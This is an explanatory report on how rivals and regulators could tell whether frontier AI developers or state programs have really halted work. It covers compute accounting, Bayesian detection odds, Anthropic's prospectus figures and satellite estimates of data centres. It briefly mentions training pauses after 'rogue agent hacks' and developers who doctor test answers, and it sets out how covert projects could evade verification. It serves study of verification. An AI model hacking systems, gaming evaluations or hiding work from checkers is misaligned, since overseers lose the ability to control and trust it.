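# Observability of private frontier AI efforts and state-run AI programs

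## What a rival would have to see to believe that AI work has stopped

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, do most of the work of building them. Governments can also run their own programs with secret funding at closed sites. In 2026 several people who lead or study these efforts argued for slowing them down, but a developer that stops has no direct way of knowing whether its competitors have stopped too.

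A rival has to judge from traces, meaning any outward evidence that AI work leaves, such as a contract, a building, a power line or a product. Observability is how well an outsider can tell what a project is doing from the evidence available. If a rival believes a false promise, it may fall behind a covert project, meaning AI development that continues in secret after its owner has promised to stop. It may also restart a race that was over if it raises a false alarm, concluding that work continues when it has ended. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states that cannot trust others to hold back may refuse to hold back themselves.

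### Chips, training runs and the watchers

AI systems run on specialised chips. Developers install these by the thousand in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between chips. The resulting computing capacity is usually called compute. One unit of compute is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. It begins with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a very large dataset. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming part. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to them. Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or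 carry out a job.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so an outsider who sees a data centre running at full power cannot tell which of them it is doing. Some inference is internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not outsiders can use that model. An unreleased model can write code and run experiments for its successor without any customer knowing it exists.

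How much can be seen also depends on who is watching. Rival companies can test products, talk to shared suppliers and hire each other's former staff. A regulator can demand records, though only from firms within its reach, and the public depends on company filings, journalists and leaks. Rival states have spies and national technical means, the arms-control term for a state's own ways of watching another without its consent, such as satellites and signals interception. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that these unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of another state's effort, for instance its investment in chips and power, but not reliably what its computers are computing.

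### What “stopped” can mean

If developers stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as before (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026). A halt is therefore a declared stop to some defined part of frontier AI development, and what a rival would have to see depends on which part. It may mean no new large training run, no further AI research (including research that AI systems do themselves), or no release of new models. Real halts have been narrower. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some reinforcement learning (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic later postponed one model's pretraining while smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News.

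Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece in Mint by researchers who advocate a global pause, says a model well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. These researchers have a reason to want evasion to look difficult, but Baker and colleagues also saw frontier development approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Assembling that much hardware requires buildings, grid connections and chip orders. If a developer stops building data centres, a satellite can photograph the empty plot.

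These traces show how much computing capacity a developer has, but not whether it is being used for training. A developer with a finished data centre could keep training and claim the load was inference for customers. Harack and colleagues note that it is very hard to classify workloads reliably, even with substantial data about hardware use and even when nobody is trying to hide anything. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, thinks in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that because the tools for checking chip use are not ready, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it.

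What a rival has to check also depends on how the halt is worded. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts a rule that permits only inference from approved models with a rule that permits training below some limit. The second is arguably harder to check, because the rival has to measure training rather than just rule it out.

A halt in research is especially hard to see. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, draws on a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, roughly one server, to work out about half of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

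Advancing the frontier, rather than just collecting promising ideas, eventually requires bigger and more visible experiments. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most consequential innovations bring a different benefit at large scale than at small scale. The work also requires people with unusual skills, and Scher puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. These people change jobs, talk and sometimes blow the whistle, which can expose a covert project. But once AI systems can do most of the research, such a project will need chips and very few people who could reveal it.

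Releases are the easiest thing for a rival to observe, but they reveal the least. Baker and colleagues list what an outsider misses by examining only public products: models that their owners use privately, dishonest developers who recognise a test and doctor the answers, and the history of how a model came to behave as it does. A developer can also keep training without releasing anything. A launch after the declared date does not prove a breach, because a developer that has stopped training can, for a while, keep releasing models it finished earlier.

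Some proposals define restraint by its result. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses “pacing” to mean moderating when developers reach a specified level of AI capability. This is closer to what a rival fears, but photographs can't show a capability level. Scher suggests independent tests for unexplained gains in a model's performance, which work only if the testers have access to the model.

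### Declared and undeclared work

Suppose a developer claims to report everything it does with its chips. A checker has to establish whether the reported work is as described and whether the developer has left anything out. Baker and colleagues divide each question into two cases. A report might be false, or it might truthfully describe something that the rules forbid. Unreported work might take place in a known data centre or a secret one.

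*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for checking known data centres, called "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the checker verifies the register (by re-running some of the jobs, for example), and the two then work out whether enough chip time remains unexplained for a violation. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified inference accounts for 7 million of them, any hidden job had to fit into the remaining 200,000. Re-running jobs requires a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order, but the checker at least knows which sites to examine.

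Harack and colleagues argue that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that no team anywhere in the country is doing a certain kind of work may take a great deal of varied evidence. Their partial remedy relies on computing power being finite. If a hypothetical country has a million H100 equivalents and inspectors account for 950,000, a covert project has at most 50,000. On the figures in Mint, that is too little for a training run far beyond the present frontier, but several thousand times what many algorithmic innovations needed. The inventory could therefore reassure a rival about giant training runs while providing almost no evidence about research.

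Even the ceiling holds only if the figure of one million is right, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret chip production would invalidate it. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so that no single site looks important. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain rather than rely heavily on spotting secret data centres.

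A cheat needs only one way through. Baker and colleagues therefore put a system's overall detection probability, the chance that someone finds a covert project within a stated time if there is one, at roughly that of its weakest check. If three checks would each catch a violation nine times in ten and the fourth only three times in ten, a sensible violator takes the fourth route and faces odds of three in ten. (The rule ignores a violator who spreads small breaches across several routes.)

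The main gap in verifying that a company has stopped is probably unreported work at a known site. To run an unknown site, a company would have to hide it from its suppliers, landlords, auditors, shareholders and government, whereas a state can enlist most of those parties or order them to keep quiet. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge of all, and describes the state violator as highly competent at security and perhaps unknown to the inspectors. Scher describes developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek as known and generally law-abiding.

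### What a year without findings is worth

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a rival is 80 per cent confident that a developer has stopped AI work, then watches for a year and finds no evidence that the work continues. If it had continued, the rival would have detected it with probability 0.9 at a company and 0.3 in a state program. Assume also that the monitoring never produces a false alarm.

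If 100 developers declare a halt, the rival's starting belief is that 80 have stopped and 20 carry on. If they are companies, monitoring exposes 18 of the 20. That leaves 82 with a clean record, 80 of whom have stopped, so the rival's confidence that any one of them has stopped rises to 80/82, or 0.976. If they are state programs, monitoring exposes only 6, which leaves 94 with a clean record and raises that confidence only to 80/94, or 0.851.

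This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. With p for the prior belief that the developer has stopped and d for the detection probability:

P(stopped, given a clean year) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

A clean year multiplies the odds of honesty by 1/(1 − d). The rival starts at 4 to 1. A company's clean year multiplies those odds by ten, to 40 to 1, while a state's multiplies them by about 1.4, to a little under 6 to 1. If d is zero, the multiplier is one and the rival has learned nothing from looking. A rival that instead starts at a probability of 0.5 ends the year at 0.909 for the company and 0.588 for the state.

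A rival has to calculate its confidence separately for each meaning of “stopped”. Monitoring power and chip deliveries might be very good at exposing a large training run but have only a 5 per cent chance of exposing small-scale research. If a year of that monitoring found nothing, the rival's confidence in a research halt would rise only from 0.8 to 0.808.

If the watch wrongly accuses one honest developer in ten, instead of none, the clean-year figures fall only to 0.973 for a company and 0.837 for a state program. But an alarm would be right about 69 per cent of the time for a company and only 43 per cent of the time for a state program. That false-alarm rate may not be far-fetched, because in the pause that Gan models, both countries keep doing safety research, so even an honest developer's chips and researchers stay busy.

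### Watching for longer

If a covert project runs a constant risk of exposure, its chance of staying hidden for t years is e^(−ht), where h is the detection rate per year. A one-year detection probability d corresponds to h = −ln(1 − d). The company's 0.9 gives a rate of about 2.3 a year and an average wait of about five months before discovery. The state's 0.3 gives a rate of about 0.36 a year and an average wait of 2.8 years. A rival therefore needs nearly six and a half years without a detection to become as sure that the state has stopped as it was of the company after one year. Short halts are hard to confirm even at the company, where six weeks without a detection raise belief that work has stopped from 0.8 to only 0.84.

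Gan uses the same formula. In a worked example, monitoring produces a finding at a rate of 0.0319 a month, which means a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret advance within twelve months and an average wait of about 31 months. Gan derives the rate from assumed payoffs, as the amount of monitoring that would just remove the incentive to cheat. The result happens to be close to that for the illustrative state program, but it isn't evidence that real watchers do that well.

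The constant rate is a simplifying assumption. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) applies the same kind of model to covert nuclear programs and acknowledges that real decisions to proliferate are not truly independent events. With AI projects, the rate might rise as a project hires and builds, or it might fall because the projects that survive the early years tend to be the well-hidden ones.

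Suppose that half of all secret state programs are so well concealed that outsiders will never find them, and that the other half face a 60 per cent chance of exposure each year. The average chance of exposure in the first year is still 30 per cent, as before, but the two cases differ in later years.

| Time without a finding | Company | State, same risk for every program | State, half the programs unfindable |
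|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 months | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| 1 year | 0.976 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| 2 years | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.873 |
| 5 years | above 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.888 |

In the last column, belief that work has stopped can never pass 0.889, however long the rival waits, because more time reveals only the careless programs. To become more confident than that, the rival would need a different kind of evidence.

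### Traces that share a source

Adding traces helps if they can fail separately. If two independent traces each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing continued work, a covert project escapes both a quarter of the time, and finding nothing on either should raise a rival's belief that work has stopped from 0.8 to 0.941. If both traces rest on the same underlying source, the project escapes both half the time, and belief should rise only to 0.889. Most real pairs lie in between, so the value of a second trace depends on how likely it was to reveal something that the first had missed.

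Anthropic's postponed pretraining is a small example. The delay appears in the company's share prospectus, in an essay by its chief executive (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and in press reports on the essay (such as Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator's blog post, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the delay, so these are not three independent confirmations. The post gives the prospectus some weight, because a false statement there carries legal risk, and accepts that something probably moved. The essay and the press reports add very little to the evidence from the prospectus.

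Physical traces can overlap in the same way. A satellite image of a data centre and a record of its electricity supply come from different instruments, but a watcher can use either only after learning where the building is, so both fail for a site that nobody has located. This is why Baker and colleagues want largely independent layers of checking, from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, so that a trick that defeats one does not defeat the rest. Signed statements from employees are weaker evidence, because an employer who can pressure one signatory can usually pressure them all. Scher considers having five or more employees from different divisions attest that no forbidden research is under way, and judges that this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

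## Company accounts, contracts and hiring

American law lets investors sue Anthropic if the prospectus it used to sell shares misled them. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Anthropic filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), nearly five months later, on 26 October, and amended it three times in November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

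OpenAI had published no prospectus by December 2026. It too had submitted a confidential draft, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the listing off until 2027, as reported by Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta have filed accounts for years, and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, listed in June. Those three have other large businesses, so their AI spending is harder to pick out. (Some Chinese developers have published prospectuses in Hong Kong.)

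Filings like these are one of several kinds of record that a rival could check after a halt.

| Record | Who must produce it | How often and how late | Penalty for a false statement | Does it separate research computing from serving customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | A company selling shares to the US public | Once, with amendments; accounts up to about four and a half months old | Investors can sue; up to 5 years in prison if wilful | Partly |
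| Quarterly and annual reports | Listed companies, including suppliers | 40–45 days after a quarter, 60–90 days after a year | Up to 20 years in prison if wilful | Partly for a developer, no for a supplier |
| Private bond and lease documents | A borrower, for its lenders | Once per deal, with no duty to publish | Lenders can sue for fraud | No |
| Job adverts | Nobody | At any time, without delay | Almost none | Only through job titles |
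| Headcount | Listed companies | Yearly, in the annual report | As for the annual report | Rarely |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; the heavier duties start at $500 million of revenue | With each new model; about every three months, to the state, on risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | No |
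| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It covers training computation, mostly in confidence |

### Anthropic's computing bill

A developer's accounts sort computing costs only coarsely by purpose. Running models for paying customers counts as cost of revenue. Training, experiments and internal deployment all count as research and development (R&D).

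Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access to Claude took at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. About two-thirds of the spending therefore falls in a category that includes both work a halt would forbid, such as a giant pretraining run, and work it might allow, such as safety experiments.

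Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split among them. Its own software spreads the work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, so probably no single supplier knows the whole split.

The wording of a prospectus can be more useful to a rival than the figures. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that the amendment of 2 November added a warning to investors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning concerns what Anthropic's models do inside the company, which its expense figures would not show.

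In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that automating AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate that research, and will not slow down alone. Listed companies have to keep their descriptions of business and risk up to date, so if Anthropic halted its research, it would have to rewrite those passages, and a rival could compare the two versions.

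### Suppliers and lenders

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by its 10 November amendment, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to 30 September 2027, and about half the total is due before the end of 2030. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment.

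The same contracts are harder to identify in the suppliers' own reports. A listed supplier has to report its revenue and, for most long contracts, the revenue it has contracted but not yet earned. It must also disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though accounting rules don't require it to name the customer.

Suppliers sometimes volunteer more detail about their customers. On an earnings call, Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips (TPUs), put Anthropic's demand at 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028 (22V Research, 2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Such figures let a rival know a year or more in advance how much hardware is coming.

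Some of Anthropic's rivals are also its suppliers, so they don't have to wait for the reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but also sell it computing power and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. SpaceX rents it Nvidia chips. Each supplier knows from its own invoices what it has delivered, although confidentiality terms may limit who inside the company can use that information.

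Lenders also receive details that the public doesn't. *Anthropic's S-1*, a blog post by Augment, a marketplace for private companies' shares, describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion. A specially created company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed. If the list of states is right, a rival would know where to look for the buildings. The post also says the parties meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, so a rival who read only the balance sheet could underestimate the hardware.

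Cash figures can mislead in a similar way. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills to Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, loans that the holder can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes both this deal and a $63 billion chip lease that Broadcom partly guarantees. If Anthropic stopped paying that lease, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, which would be hard to miss in Broadcom's accounts. But Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so a halt would give it no immediate reason to default.

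### Job adverts and headcount

Job adverts are the fastest of these records. If a developer had declared an end to new training runs and then advertised for engineers to run its next pretraining, a rival would have good reason to question the declaration. A year without such adverts would be much weaker evidence that training had stopped, because a covert project can move people from other teams or approach them privately. Adverts can also be out of date, because companies leave them up after filling or abandoning the job.

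Visa paperwork is a little more reliable. An American employer that wants to hire on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled foreign workers, must give the Department of Labor the job title, workplace and wage. The department publishes this data quarterly, and an employer that lies risks fines and a ban from the programme. The job titles are the least useful part, because several AI companies call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whether they train models or study model safety.

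Total headcount is becoming a poorer guide to research. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the twelve months to September, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue over those months was about $35 billion, which implies a workforce of a little over 5,000. In September Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code, and the average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Code volume is a crude measure of progress, but a rival counting only engineers would have missed most of this increase.

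### Reports required by AI safety laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model it releases. A developer that releases nothing does not have to publish a new model report, even if it is training all year. It must still send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries could contain a good deal of information about an unreleased model, but the public has no right to see them.

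The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A false claim to have stopped training might not violate that ban unless the developer had presented the halt as a safety measure. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, the amount Anthropic spent on compute every 23 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat offences.

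The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notice of a new training run. Developers plan the computation for a large run in advance, so the two-week period for notifying the European Commission can begin before training does. Developers must also record the computation and energy they use, and show the Commission those records on request. The possible fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on just the first nine months of 2026.

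However, the Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a developer could argue that a model it keeps for its own research is not covered. The Act also exempts systems used solely for defence or national security. Developers send the notice to the Commission, so a rival company might not learn of it until much later.

### A halt in the accounts, quarter by quarter

Suppose Anthropic announced on 1 January 2027 that it would start no new training runs. (It has made no such announcement.) Its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March, would have to mention the halt, but the accounts in it would cover only the period before. The company would publish its first accounts from after the halt, covering January to March, by mid-May.

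The second quarter of 2026 gives an example of how the halt might change the accounts. UA.News puts Anthropic's compute costs for that quarter at $5.6 billion, which the example splits in the proportions that Tom's Hardware estimated for the half-year. The example also assumes that a third of the R&D computing went on training runs that the halt would forbid. This share is only illustrative, because Anthropic gives no figure for it.

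| $ billion per quarter | Paying customers | Free access | Training, research and internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Real halt, chips move to customers | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Real halt, chips move to permitted research | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| False halt, training continues | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

If the company stopped the forbidden training and used the chips to serve customers, its cost of revenue would rise and its R&D spending would fall in the first quarter of 2027. If it used the chips for permitted research instead, its accounts would look the same as if it had lied about stopping, because forbidden training is also correctly recorded as R&D.

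Growth in spending could hide even a halt that would otherwise be visible. Anthropic's compute bill rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second. If R&D stayed the same share of the bill, it grew by about $1.5 billion, more than the $1.2 billion that the halt removes in this example. A rival would see only that R&D spending had grown more slowly than usual, and would have to guess why.

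Spending on computing rented at short notice might fall sooner after a real halt in training. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on these rentals in the third quarter of 2026 and said they cost much more than capacity under long contracts. After a halt, the company could serve customers on the chips that training had used and let the expensive rentals lapse. But the rentals might lapse anyway as cheaper capacity from the long contracts arrives, and Anthropic may not publish the figure every quarter.

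Amazon, Google and Broadcom would report much the same income from their contracts with Anthropic in 2027 whether the halt was real or false. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion up to April 2036 and Google about $121 billion up to 2033, and must pay the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave its five-year Broadcom leases, which carry $161.2 billion in rent, only by defaulting.

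SpaceX is the main exception. Anthropic agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as it could, all payments would stop by around the end of June 2027.

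SpaceX's accounts for July to September would be the first to cover a full quarter without that income of up to $9.3 billion. They would arrive in mid-November, more than ten months after the halt. The news could come out sooner, because a listed company that receives notice ending a major contract generally must announce it within four business days.

Giving up that much capacity would be fairly good evidence of a halt, since a developer in a race would want to keep it. It wouldn't be proof, because a covert project could continue on the chips from Google and Amazon. A company that had honestly halted might also keep the SpaceX chips, since Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute and it could therefore use them immediately.

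### Why an honest company keeps spending

Developers buy computing capacity long before they use it. Anthropic says it buys 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of the capacity arriving in 2027 reflects decisions made in 2025 and 2026. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 averages $17.7 billion a quarter, more than three times the compute bill for the second quarter of 2026. Payments and accounting costs don't match quarter by quarter, but the gap is so large that spending would almost certainly rise through 2027 even if every training run had stopped on 1 January.

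Anthropic has limited room to cut spending. Reuters reported that about 80 per cent of the $518 billion of planned spending in an earlier confidential draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026) presents this mismatch as a threat to profit margins in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The mismatch also matters for trust between rivals. If Anthropic stopped improving its models and others didn't, it would lose customers and still have to pay for the idle chips. To outsiders, an honest company in that position would look well equipped for a covert project.

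A rival who treated high spending as proof of cheating would therefore raise many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that spending stays high for a year in 90 per cent of real halts and 98 per cent of false ones. If 100 developers declared a halt, 80 of them honestly, the rival would accuse 72 honest developers and about 20 cheats. The accusations would be right only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if the rival accused developers at random. High spending should therefore lower the rival's confidence that a halt is real only from 80 to 78.6 per cent. A real fall in spending should raise it to 95 per cent, but few honest developers could produce one within a year.

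Anthropic suspended some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026. In the third quarter its revenue rose 47 per cent and it made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for its donation-matching programme. A rival could not have worked out from those results that any training had stopped. The suspension was narrow, so this is weak evidence about how a full halt would affect a company's accounts.

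The long contracts can also hide a breach, because a covert project would not need a new contract. If it used a twentieth of the capacity behind the $70.7 billion, it would have about $3.5 billion worth of compute in a year. That is nearly half of the $7.3 billion Anthropic spent on compute in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

### Companies that have not listed

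A private American company does not have to publish accounts. It commits fraud if it lies to its investors, but they usually agree to keep what they learn confidential. Outsiders have to piece together its finances from leaks and the filings of listed companies that deal with it.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, shows what investors' filings revealed about Anthropic before it listed. Amazon's quarterly report recorded $8.0 billion of convertible notes and a credit facility that became available as Amazon met targets for delivering compute. Investment funds published the value of their Anthropic holdings every quarter, and one had about 18 per cent of its assets in Anthropic. A rival could learn from these filings that Anthropic was receiving money and hardware, but not how Anthropic divided its computing.

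Leaks can be out of date by the time they appear. Reuters published the $518 billion figure on 29 September, and the amendment of 2 November gave $895.4 billion. Some of that gap comes from new contracts and different ways of counting. Even the SEC had no complete table until the November amendment, because Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing of 26 October.

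OpenAI is still private and does not yet have to publish its accounts. UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that he thought it likely to be ready to list in 2027. In the meantime, it has stepped up its fundraising. OpenAI can put off publishing its accounts as long as private investors supply the money. If it declared a halt before listing, a rival would have to look for signs of the halt in its suppliers' reports, but long contracts would keep OpenAI's payments to them going.

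## Data centres seen from outside

OpenAI publishes no accounts, but satellites can photograph the eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, where it uses roughly a million H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That estimate comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of large AI data centres. A rival could repeat most of the work, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the sources and formulas. An analyst finds the site, estimates how much power its computers can use, and uses that figure to estimate how many chips it could hold.

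### Finding a site

Analysts usually start looking for a data centre from a written source, such as a news report. The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's analysts read that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county and found a large, freshly cleared area with new buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, the analysts found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

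From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimetres.

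Permits can show what a company plans to build as well as what it has built. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand. But a growing share of the largest AI sites have much less generator capacity than that, so an analyst who relied on the permit alone could badly underestimate their power demand.

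### From fans to chips

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment has to keep pace with them. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team counts cooling units because it often has little other information about power. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

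IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the site's peak power demand.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their total cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW, so the estimate was within 1% of the permit-based figure.

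The computers' power is harder to estimate. With the usual overheads, 210.5 MW of cooling could serve at least 175 MW of computers, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. Spare cooling towers may explain much of the difference. An analyst who counted every fan correctly but had no other evidence could overestimate the computers' power by a factor of two.

The last step converts power into chips:

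Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The 1.74 covers the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment. An image can't show which chips are inside a data centre, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power for each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW is IT power. If the chips are Nvidia B200s, each draws about 1.2 kilowatts, or 2.1 kilowatts with its share of the other equipment, so a building could run about 49,000 of them. A B200 does about 2.5 times as much computing as an H100, so that would provide roughly 125,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 127,000.

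### Abilene, building by building

The dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* come from a mixture of images, filings and company statements.

| Date | Evidence | Estimated capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | Building 1 looks finished, with cars parked neatly outside; trucks and construction equipment remain at Building 2 | 127,000 |
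| 24 December 2025 | A state filing gives this as Building 2's completion date, and images are consistent with it | 255,000 |
| 23 May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March; Epoch AI allows time for them to start up | 509,000 |
| 10 September 2026 | Oracle, which owns the chips, says it has delivered six of the eight buildings | 764,000 |
| 1 November 2026 | Epoch AI assumes Buildings 7 and 8 took about as long as Building 3 | 1,019,000 |

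A rival watching the site would have had sixteen months' warning between the first bulldozers and the first working building. It would have found it harder to tell when later buildings began operating. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on 24 March 2026, but they had fewer cars outside than the first two, and a month later Oracle still reported only 200 MW in operation.

The last quarter of the million H100e is the least certain. The latest image is from late July, when Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs but workers were still fitting them out. Oracle confirmed two of those four in September and gave no date for the others.

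### How wrong the estimate can be

Epoch AI says that a site's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts. The same equipment can remove different amounts of heat, depending on factors such as fan speed. In practice the errors have been smaller, and Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimated an unannounced site's IT power at 100 MW, the true figure would probably be between 71 and 140 MW, but could be anywhere from 50 to 200 MW. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the sites it used to measure the errors, so the model may be less accurate for unfamiliar sites.

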